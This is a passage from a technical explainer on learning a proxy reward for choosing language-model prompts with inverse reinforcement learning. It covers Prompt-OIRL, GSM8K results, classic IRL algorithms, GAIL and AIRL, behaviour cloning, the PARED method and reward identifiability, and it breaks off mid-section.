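# Learning a proxy reward from rated prompts with inverse reinforcement learning

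## Why learn a reward for prompts at all?

Learning a proxy reward from rated prompts is a technique for choosing how to word a request to a language model. A language model is a program that takes in text and replies with text, and whether it answers correctly can depend on wording that doesn't change what is being asked. The technique trains a small predictor on records of which wordings led to right answers in past trials. Given a new question and a candidate wording, the predictor estimates whether the model would answer correctly, without running the model. Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) introduced a version called Prompt-OIRL in *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* and tried it on school arithmetic.

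### Queries, prompts and rewards

The *query*, written $x$, is the question or task that a user wants answered. The *prompt*, $\pi$, is an instruction added to the query. The most famous prompt is probably "Let's think step by step". Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 that this generic sentence improves results on many benchmarks, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a prompt handwritten for the task often improves them more. The *target model*, $\ell$, is the language model that receives the query and prompt together and produces the answer.

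Sun and colleagues treat a prompt as a function that turns the query $x$ into a longer text $\pi(x)$. The target model then returns the answer $\hat{y} = \ell(\pi(x))$. The *true reward* $r(y^*, \hat{y})$ measures how good the model's answer is, where $y^*$ is the correct answer. For arithmetic, the reward is 1 if $\hat{y}$ matches $y^*$ and 0 otherwise.

The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program observes a situation (the *state*), does something (the *action*) and receives a number (the *reward*). Over many rounds, it shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe reinforcement learning as discovering successful actions and then repeating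 them.

In a board game this is hard, because one reward arrives after a long chain of moves and the program has to work out which of them deserved it. Choosing a prompt is a much simpler problem in that respect. The state is the query, the action is the choice of prompt, and the episode is over after one step. A policy here is nothing more than a rule that assigns a prompt to each query. "Always use the same prompt" is a policy too, if a dull one. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning usually write $\pi$ for the policy. Here it stands for the prompt.)

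### One prompt for all queries, or one for each

Most research on prompts has looked for that dull policy. Given a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of queries with known answers, the aim is the *best single prompt*, the one with the highest average true reward:

$$\bar{\pi}^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y^*) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ r(y^*, \ell(\pi(x))) \right]$$

Sun and colleagues replace it with *query-dependent selection*, which drops the average and looks for the best prompt on each query $x^{(i)}$ separately:

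$$\pi^*_i = \arg\max_{\pi} \; r(y^{*(i)}, \ell(\pi(x^{(i)})))$$

If the true reward is known, query-dependent selection can never do worse. The proof takes two lines. On any one query, the best single prompt is among the candidates, so the highest reward that any candidate earns there is at least as high as the reward that the best single prompt earns. Since this holds for every query, it holds for the average:

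$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\pi} r(y^{*(i)}, \ell(\pi(x^{(i)}))) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(y^{*(i)}, \ell(\pi(x^{(i)})))$$

The two sides are equal only when a single prompt is at least as good as every other candidate on every query in the dataset. Sun and colleagues give worked examples where this fails badly. The table below shows four of them, with answers from the May 2023 version of OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5-turbo. The columns show its answers with no prompt, the step-by-step sentence, an instruction found by the search algorithm APE, and a prompt to imagine three experts working together.

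| Query | Correct | No prompt | Step by step | APE | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potted plants left after a giveaway | 58 | **58** | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A runner's speed, in miles per hour | 10 | 3.33 | **10** | 6.67 and 13.33 | 15 |
| Yards between winner and loser of a running contest | 80 | 140 | 1,320 | **80** | 1,420 |
| Sticky notes in a package | 163 | 300 | none | 197 | **163** |

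Each column has one correct answer out of four. A chooser who knew the outcomes in advance would get all four right. The cases were picked to make the point, so the proportions are not meaningful, but they show that "think step by step" can turn a right answer into a wrong one. On the potted plants query, the model wrote out its steps neatly but left out the 18 plants that had arrived the day before.

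The guarantee applies only to selections made with the true reward, not to those made with an estimate. In the table, a chooser who guesses the outcomes badly can end up with a wrong answer in every row and score zero, which is worse than any fixed column.

### How much there is to gain

Sun and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-turbo with six known prompts on GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems with 1,319 test questions. The model solved 67.2% of the questions with the best single prompt. It would have solved 87.2% with an *oracle*, an imaginary chooser that picks a working prompt for each question if any of the six works. The choice of prompt alone accounts for this difference of 20 percentage points, or roughly 260 questions. All six prompts failed on the remaining 12.8%. The gap was wider with weaker models, where the oracle would have raised the score from 39.4% to 75.4%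 for TigerBot-13B-Chat and from 24.8% to 58.2% for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

These figures come from 2023 models, so they are better read as motivation for the method than as an estimate of its benefit today. They probably overstate its benefit even for 2023, because a language model may answer the same text differently on different runs. Suppose that prompts made no difference and a model solved each question at random half the time. A single prompt would score 50%. An oracle picking among six independent attempts would score $1 - 0.5^6$, or about 98%, and the whole gap would be luck. The dataset behind the GSM8K figures holds one outcome for each pair of query and prompt, so it can't separate luck from the effect of the wording.

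Repeated trials suggest that a prompt's wording matters too. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 graduate-level science questions to GPT-4o, a hundred times each with a polite opening ("Please answer the following question") and a hundred times each with a commanding one ("I order you to"). They found no significant difference over the whole set, but on single questions the gap reached 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, but gaps that large over a hundred trials would remain significant after any reasonable correction. So two prompts can be equally good on average and still perform very differently on particular questions.

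That matters for the newer evidence, which is mostly about averages. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three very different prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, so selecting prompts could raise its best score by at most 1.2 points. The smallest model scored 56.7%, 57.9% and 56.6%, but we can't tell from these averages whether it failed on the same questions each time. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model of that name, has the same limitation. It reports that average accuracy on four benchmarks varied across prompts, with a standard deviation below one point for that model and up to 1.9 points for another, GPT-OSS 20B.

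In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) tested seven open models on GSM8K and three other benchmarks and found that the prompting style changed which model performed best. Their oracle, which picks the best combination of model and prompt for each benchmark, gained only modestly over the best fixed combination. But it did not choose separately for each query, so it could not detect the kind of differences that Meincke and colleagues measured. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, holds that sensitivity to prompts has changed form, and that later models may react to the requested output format or the available tools, where older ones reacted to the choice of examples. For school arithmetic with a leading model, choosing better prompts very likely now brings little improvement. It may still help small models and hard questions a good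 deal, but the studies above don't measure this.

### Two obstacles

We would not need to learn a reward if we could look up the true reward for every query and every prompt, but two problems prevent this.

The true reward can't be computed when a user asks a question, because it compares the model's answer with the correct answer, which is unknown. Running all six prompts doesn't help much, since it gives up to six different answers and no way to tell which is right. Sun and van der Schaar describe the same problem in language modelling generally. Generated text has no equivalent of the rule that determines who wins a game, so the reward has to be learned from data.

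The other obstacle is that each trial on the target model costs money. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Sun and colleagues estimate about $1 to test one prompt on 10,000 questions in their introduction, but about $3 for 5,000 questions in their appendix, which is six times as much per answer. Both sums are small, but reinforcement learning by trial and error often takes millions of attempts even when there are only a few actions to choose from, and here the actions are all the instructions that anyone could write in English. At the appendix's rate, a million attempts cost about $600 for one model and one kind of task. Trying several prompts on every incoming query also multiplies the running cost for as long as the system is in service.

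A *proxy reward* is a learned function meant to predict the true reward from the query and the prompt alone, without a correct answer or a call to the target model. Prompt-OIRL trains it as an ordinary yes-or-no classifier on the recorded trials.

The oracle figures don't show whether a proxy can close the gap, because the oracle uses the correctness of the answers, while the proxy has only the text of the question and the prompt. A proxy can learn which prompts suit which questions if the text reveals a pattern, such as many-step problems going better with step-by-step instructions. But if a question responds to politeness for no reason visible in its text, no amount of data will let the proxy close that part of the gap. Meincke and colleagues could not explain why particular questions responded as they did, which is not encouraging, although their two prompts differ only in tone, while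 the six arithmetic prompts differ in the method they ask for.

Learning a reward is also only one way to fit prompts to queries. *TRPrompt* (2025) lists Prompt-OIRL beside QPO, which trains a small language model to write a new prompt for each query. Other methods have a language model criticise and revise the prompt in words, or use signals from inside the target model, which customers who reach the model over the internet usually can't access. *Knowing How to Edit* (2025) objects that reward models like the one in Prompt-OIRL are black boxes. A score can rank two prompts, but it doesn't show how to improve either. This matters little when picking from a fixed list, but it is a serious limitation when writing better prompts.

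### Who rated the prompts

In the main method, experts and search algorithms wrote the "expert-rated" prompts, and an automatic check against known answers, rather than a person, rated them.

Sun and colleagues took the six prompts in their experiments from earlier work. One is the bare phrase "The answer is:". Others are Kojima and colleagues' step-by-step sentence, an instruction to split the question into sub-questions, and two prompts that have the model play a group of experts. The sixth is a longer step-by-step instruction from APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), a program that asks a language model for candidate instructions, scores them by trying them out, and then produces variants of the best. To rate the prompts, one runs the target model on each query with each prompt and compares the result with the answer key. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, so six prompts give 44,838 question-prompt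 pairs, each marked 1 or 0. Sun and colleagues describe such records as a by-product of research already done, since anyone who benchmarks a new prompt produces them, but they complain that few researchers publish them. The trials still cost money, about $27 for the GSM8K set at the appendix's rate, but somebody pays for them only once.

An automatic check is easy to run and consistent, but it is only as accurate as its answer key. In one published example, a man named Steve eats six tomatoes a day, twice as many as his girlfriend. A vine yields three tomatoes a week, and the question asks how many vines "he" needs. The key includes the girlfriend's tomatoes and gives 21. Without a prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo counted only Steve's and answered 14. The check marks this wrong, though many readers would consider 14 the better answer. A proxy trained on these ratings would learn that the APE prompt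 works on this query and the bare question does not.

Sun and colleagues suggest using human raters in future work. Paid annotators or everyday users might try several prompts on a task of their own and grade the language model's answers. That would open the method to tasks without an answer key, such as summaries or letters. The score would then measure one person's opinion of an answer instead of its agreement with a key.

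The paper calls its records "demonstrations", which can be misleading. Elsewhere in the field, a demonstration is a log of what a skilled person did, with no score attached. The paper's records are ratings, because every entry has a score and failures are included along with successes.

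## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward from expert behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Most IRL methods use demonstrations without scores. For example, they might observe the distance a driver keeps from the car ahead, without being given a reward value for that distance, and infer which rewards would make that driving sensible.

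Inverse reinforcement learning is useful because ordinary reinforcement learning needs someone to write a reward function, which can be hard. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that this is not trivial even for a robot that uses camera images to push a peg into a hole. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for "driving well".

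### A decision process with the reward left out

The usual setting is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It has six parts:

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, \gamma, \rho_0, R)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The initial state is drawn from $\rho_0$, and $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$. An MDP without $R$ is written MDP\R. Given an MDP\R and a set of demonstrations, IRL looks for the missing $R$. Since $\pi$ already stands for the prompt, $q(a \mid s)$ denotes a policy, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

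Sun and van der Schaar fit text generation into this framework by treating the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The transition appends the token to the text, so everything except the reward is known exactly. Choosing a prompt takes only one step, which avoids several of the difficulties below.

### Rewards that would make the expert optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Suppose we know what the expert does in every state, and number the actions in each state so that the expert's choice is always $a_1$. Let $V(s)$ be the expert's expected total discounted reward from state $s$ onwards. This is the reward in $s$ plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by $\gamma$, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, where $V$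 and $R$ are vectors with one entry per state and $P_{a_1}$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for the expert's action. Solving for $V$ gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$.

The expert's policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to better next states. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this from the standard condition for optimality. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the expert does there, so it drops out of the comparison. That leaves one inequality per state for every alternative action $a$:

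$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

These conditions are linear in $R$, so a standard linear-programming solver can handle them. Unfortunately $R = 0$ satisfies them all, because every policy is optimal when nothing matters. Ng and Russell therefore need some rule for choosing among the rewards that pass. In the version that Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, teaches, the solver maximises the total advantage of the expert's action over the alternatives, minus a penalty:

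$$\sum_{s} \sum_{a \ne a_1} \left[ (P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \right](s) \; - \; \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1$$

The penalty is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and it favours rewards that are zero in most states. A cap $R_{\max}$ on the size of the rewards keeps the solution finite.

In a house with two rooms, for example, suppose one action takes you to room 1 and the other to room 2, wherever you are, and the expert always chooses room 2. The inequality then reduces to $R(2) \ge R(1)$, and the objective becomes $2(R(2) - R(1)) - \lambda(|R(1)| + |R(2)|)$. With a cap of 1 and $\lambda$ below 2, the solver returns $R(2) = 1$ and $R(1) = -1$. With $\lambda$ above 2, it returns zero for both. The expert's behaviour fixed only the order of the rooms, and the numbers came from our choice of cap and penalty. More data would not necessarily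 help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

The method also assumes an expert who never makes mistakes. For large state spaces, one can write the reward as a weighted sum of features, check only a sample of the inequalities, and replace the strict conditions with penalties in case no reward satisfies them. Ng and Russell gave another algorithm for cases where only sampled behaviour is available. Parr considers it an important first step but not very practical.

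### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng set an easier target. Their learner only has to perform about as well as the expert under the expert's reward, even if it never finds that reward.

They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$. The features $\phi(s)$ are $k$ numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a state, such as whether the car has just hit another or which lane it is in. The weights $w^*$ are unknown. A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates on average:

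$$\mu(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \;\middle|\; q \right]$$

The policy's expected total reward is then simply $w^* \cdot \mu(q)$. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$, then for any weights of length at most 1 the two total rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$:

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(q) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \le \lVert w^* \rVert_2 \, \lVert \mu(q) - \mu_E \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

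So it's enough to match the features. The algorithm does this by guessing rewards and correcting them:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. Stop if $t \le \epsilon$.
4. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$.
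5. Compute the feature expectations of that policy and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse part, a guess at what the expert wants that the learner's policies have not yet achieved. When the loop ends, the designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or have one picked at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a number of rounds of order $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$. They also show that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the result comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert if the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfies

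$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

This guarantee is very cautious. For one of the paper's experiments, with 64 features and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations to come within a tenth of the largest possible total reward with 95% confidence. In the experiment, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance.

They also tried the method in a driving simulator. One of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) to "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible), and the algorithm reproduced each style recognisably. The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one, so the signs matched the styles. But the theory guarantees only the performance of the policy, not the accuracy of the weights. The proof therefore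 gives no assurance that the learned reward can be used on its own, for instance to score options that the expert never faced.

### Experts who are not consistent

Suppose that for one query an expert picks prompt A 60 times, prompt B 30 times and prompt C 10 times. The expert probably thinks A is better than the other two but doesn't choose it every time. If we assumed instead that the expert always picks the prompt with the highest reward, all three prompts would have to have the same reward, and the uneven counts would be meaningless.

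Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the perfect expert with one who chooses at random but favours higher rewards. Many different distributions over behaviour match the expert's average features. They take the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one, so that the model adds no preference that the features don't call for. For a path $\zeta$ whose features add up to $f_\zeta$, the probability is

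$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerators over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.72.

The algorithm finds $\theta$ by maximising the probability of the demonstrations. The gradient, which gives the direction to adjust the weights, is the expert's average features minus the features expected under the current weights. If the expert drives on motorways more than the current weights predict, the weight on motorways goes up. Adding up every path individually is impractical for large problems, so the algorithm works backwards from the end states, summing the exponentiated rewards of all paths onward from each state. The ratios of these sums give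 the probability of each action. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. The algorithm uses these visit counts to calculate the expected features and update $\theta$, and repeats the process until the expected features match the expert's.

With one query and three prompts, we can do all of this by hand. The path is a single choice, so the model says

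$$P(A) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)} + e^{r(C)}}$$

and likewise for B and C. If all three rewards start at zero, the model gives each prompt a probability of one third. The gradient per choice is then $0.60 - 0.33 = +0.27$ for A, −0.03 for B and −0.23 for C. Adding these to the rewards moves the probabilities to about 43%, 32% and 26%. Further steps bring them to 60%, 30% and 10%, where the gradient is zero. At that point the normalising sum cancels from any ratio of two probabilities:

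$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{r(A) - r(B)} = 2, \qquad r(A) - r(B) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

$$\frac{P(B)}{P(C)} = e^{r(B) - r(C)} = 3, \qquad r(B) - r(C) = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

If we set $r(C)$ to 0, then $r(B)$ is 1.10 and $r(A)$ is 1.79. The probabilities determine only the differences between the rewards, because adding the same number to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A hundred choices give only rough estimates of these differences. The usual standard error for the logarithm of a ratio of counts gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.69 ± 0.44 for the first and 1.10 ± 0.72 for the second. If the expert had never picked C, the best-fitting reward for C would be minus infinity, so in practice one has to add a penalty on large values. The estimates describe how strongly this expert leans towards A, and the calculation gives the same 0.69 whether the expert likes A because it is short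 or because it produces more correct answers.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the full method on a much larger problem, predicting the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 states, and 22 features described a route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. Given where a trip began and ended, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The predicted fastest route shared 72.4%, and the best rival IRL model's route shared 77.7%. The advantage over that rival is statistically significant but only about one percentage point.

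That competing model assigned probabilities to actions one junction at a time, which distorts the probabilities of routes when they branch unevenly. For example, one turning might lead to a single route and the other might later split into two, with all three routes equally good. The junction-by-junction model gives these routes probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. When there is only one choice to make, as with prompts, the two models are identical.

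### Getting the reward from a discriminator

All these methods need a lot of computation because, each time they revise the reward, they have to work out how to behave under it, or at least how the model would behave. Ho, Gupta and Ermon object in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* that this step rules out large environments, and that performance can suffer badly when it isn't solved properly.

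Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, trains a policy and a *discriminator* together instead. The discriminator $D(s, a)$ is a classifier that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the learner. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

In each cycle, the learner acts, the discriminator trains on the new sample, and the learner updates its policy using $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$ as the reward. This reward is higher for behaviour that looks more like the expert's. With enough data and no limit on its form, the best discriminator is the expert's share of the combined frequency, $D^* = \mu/(\mu + q)$, where $\mu$ and $q$ are how often the expert and the learner produce a given state and action.

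Suppose the learner starts by choosing evenly among the three prompts. The ideal discriminator gives A a probability of $0.60/(0.60 + 0.33) = 0.64$, B 0.47 and C 0.23. The corresponding rewards are 1.03, 0.64 and 0.26, so the learner shifts towards A. If it eventually matches the expert exactly, $D^*$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for every prompt. GAIL has then produced a good policy, but its reward is useless because it no longer distinguishes between the prompts.

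Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by giving the discriminator a fixed form:

$$D(s, a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + q(a \mid s)}$$

The learner's own probability $q$ appears explicitly in the formula, so the trainable part $f$ doesn't have to account for it. Setting the formula equal to the ideal discriminator gives $f = \log \mu(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the expert's choice probability. For the three prompts, $f$ is −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. The differences are 0.69 and 1.10, the same as in the maximum-entropy answer, and they don't change once the learner matches the expert. In longer tasks, $f$ also includes the value of later steps, and AIRL adds a correction term to separate that value from the immediate reward.

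Parr describes GAIL's experimental results as impressive compared with earlier approaches, but warns that adversarial training is "fiddly". The two networks have to improve at compatible rates, and no single quantity goes steadily up.

### Why not just copy the expert?

*Behaviour cloning* skips the reward altogether. It treats each demonstration as a labelled example, with the state as input and the expert's action as the correct label, and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning:

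$$q_{\text{BC}} = \arg\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{demonstrations}} \left[ \log q(a \mid s) \right]$$

The standard objection is that small errors compound. A cloned driver who drifts slightly off the expert's line reaches a position that no demonstration covers, makes a worse mistake there, and drifts further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell put bounds on this in 2011. Say a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone departs from the expert's action with average probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. Until its first mistake the clone is where the expert would be. After a mistake at step $t$, anything may happen, at a cost of at most $T - t + 1$. Adding up over all steps, the extra cost is at most

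$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t (T - t + 1) \le T^2 \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the chance of a mistake at step $t$. A clone that errs 1% of the time over 100 steps has a bound of 100, the cost of the whole task, so the bound promises nothing.

DAgger addresses this by letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, and training on the answers. $\epsilon$ then measures mistakes in the learner's own states, and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T\epsilon$, multiplied by a factor for how much cost one mistake can add before the expert would recover. If that factor is 1, the same figures give a bound of 1 instead of 100. This improvement comes from access to the expert during training, which IRL does not generally provide. However, IRL methods that let the learner act have a related advantage, because they also train on the states the learner reaches.

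Abbeel and Ng compared their IRL method with copying the expert on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where a few regions carried a reward and 30% of moves did not go as intended. The simplest copier repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than IRL to approach the expert's performance. Two other copiers used one rule for each region, which helped at first, but the rules were too crude to reach the expert's level. The reward was easier to learn than the policy because it could be described with only 64 numbers, while the right move depends on the agent's position and where the rewards are.

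For choosing prompts, though, $T$ is 1, so the two bounds have the same order and there are no later steps for an error to affect. Compounding error, the best-known argument for IRL, therefore doesn't apply here. Behaviour cloning and maximum-entropy IRL both give a policy of 60%, 30% and 10% on the hundred recorded choices, because they maximise the same likelihood, one over probabilities and the other over rewards. The reward is still useful as a score. A learner can use it to choose A every time instead of reproducing the expert's lapses, and if the score depends on the wording of the prompt, it can also apply to a prompt that the expert never considered.

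### Learning from a fixed record

IRL methods usually assume that the learner can try actions or at least compute their outcomes. Abbeel and Ng's method needs the feature expectations of each new policy, and GAIL needs fresh samples from the learner. In offline IRL, the learner has only a fixed record and cannot test an action to see where it leads.

In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues also learned from a fixed record, and their program never drove a taxi. But it had a road map, which showed where each untaken turn would have led. Without the map, the record shows only the consequences of turns that drivers took. A program can estimate a map from the same record, but the estimate is worst where drivers rarely went, and a planner may find an attractive route there that doesn't exist. Sun and van der Schaar list the inability to explore alternatives to the recorded actions as the main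 difficulty of the offline setting, because it confines the learned policy to what the data cover and can stop it from improving on the demonstrations.

No further state follows a prompt, so an offline learner has no transitions to estimate. It still lacks the rewards for prompts that nobody tried.

The offline problem is even easier when the data includes scores. Parr calls this the "Olympic judges problem", in which we see a skater's routine and its score and want to know what the judges value. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total score is the same weighted sum of the features accumulated over the routine, and linear regression recovers the weights. This method doesn't need a model of the environment or assume that the skaters are any good, and bad routines are as informative as good ones. The rated prompts in Prompt-OIRL are this kind of data.

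### PARED: a small reward for language models

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) applies the discriminator idea to a language model's written responses. Its method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), reduces each response to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, assigned by another language model, Gemma 3 27B. Five measure how far the response belongs to each of five automatically derived topics, and the last is its length. A logistic classifier then learns to separate demonstrations from the model's own responses, using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The classifier has 44 weights and a constant, few enough for a person to read. The reward of a response is $\log D$, where $D$ is the estimated probability that the response is a demonstration.

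GPT-5.1 wrote all 4,000 demonstrations by answering 2,000 requests twice, once under instructions for adult users and once under instructions for children. Each audience had its own classifier.

One experiment fits the reward offline. The classifiers train once on stored responses and then stay fixed while they choose among 16 candidate answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. A random held-out demonstration outscored a random response from the model 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. Using the classifiers to select answers helped much less. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the top-scoring answer to a random other candidate in 58.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% interval 54.4% to 61.9%). For adults alone, it did so in 54.1%, which could be chance. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 candidates were too similar. Selection is also harder than the task the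 classifiers trained for, because they learned to tell GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS's, which doesn't require telling a good GPT-OSS answer from a bad one.

Their main method trains the language model on the reward and refits the classifier as the model changes. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model to the model it started from. "Fine-tuning" is behaviour cloning, which trains the model to reproduce the demonstrations. The last row replaces the learned reward with the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

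| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen2.5-3B, 500 demonstrations | Gemma 3 4B, 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0 | 57.9 | 50.1 |
| PARED only | 72.1 | 64.6 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8 | 65.5 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then average score | 73.8 | – | 75.9 |

Running PARED after fine-tuning gave better results than fine-tuning alone in all three settings, which suggests that the demonstrations contain information that copying them didn't extract. With Qwen and 4,000 demonstrations, PARED also did slightly better than the 82.0% reached by DPO, a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, though the intervals overlap. With Gemma, however, the plain average of two scores beat the learned reward by 14 points, so the weights that PARED learned from demonstrations were worse than equal weights. Those two scores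 come from a language model's judgement, so the reward doesn't depend only on the demonstrations.

Refitting the classifier raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%, mostly by correcting for one badly chosen feature, response length. The frozen classifier put a positive weight on length, so when the researchers trained the fine-tuned Qwen model against it, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored a random response from the model above a random demonstration about 92% of the time. With the length feature removed, the win rate was 83.7% with a frozen classifier and 84.6% with a refitted one. Removing the feature also raised the win rate of PARED without fine-tuning from 72.1% to 84.6%.

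It is less clear why the method works when it does. In theory, the learner improves by bringing its features closer to those of the demonstrations. The measured distance between them fell by 69% when Qwen trained with PARED alone, but it grew in the runs that began with fine-tuning, even though those gave the best win rate in the table. The evidence also comes from a single automatic judge, which may just favour a certain style, and the reported intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

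A more basic limitation for choosing prompts is that all of PARED's features describe or depend on the response, so it cannot score anything until the target model has answered.

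## How much of the reward can demonstrations or ratings pin down?

Suppose an expert always chooses prompt A over B and C for a certain query. Any reward that is at least as high for A as for B and C fits this behavior. The rewards for A, B and C might be 1, 0 and 0, or 0.9, 0.89 and 0.2, or all zero, and more demonstrations wouldn't rule out any of these.

A reward is *identifiable* from some kind of data if only one reward fits an unlimited amount of it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible for several kinds of data. It also points out that ambiguity does no harm if every remaining reward gives the same result in the intended use. For example, the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0.9, 0.89, 0.2 work equally well for picking a prompt for this query, because both rank A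 first. But they differ on how often the answer will be right and on which prompt to use when A is unavailable.

### Changes that make no difference to behaviour

In a general Markov decision process, three kinds of change to a reward preserve its ranking of policies. One is *scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Another is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole path, all the added terms cancel except the first:

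$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left( \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Potential-based reward shaping is like paying drivers a bonus when they enter a town and taking it back, with interest, when they leave. The bonuses change the total for every route from the same starting point by the same amount, so the best route is still the best.

The third change is *redistribution*, which shifts reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For a fair coin flip, a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails has the same average as 0.5 for either. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

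For the noisy expert of maximum-entropy IRL, Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward that fits the behaviour:

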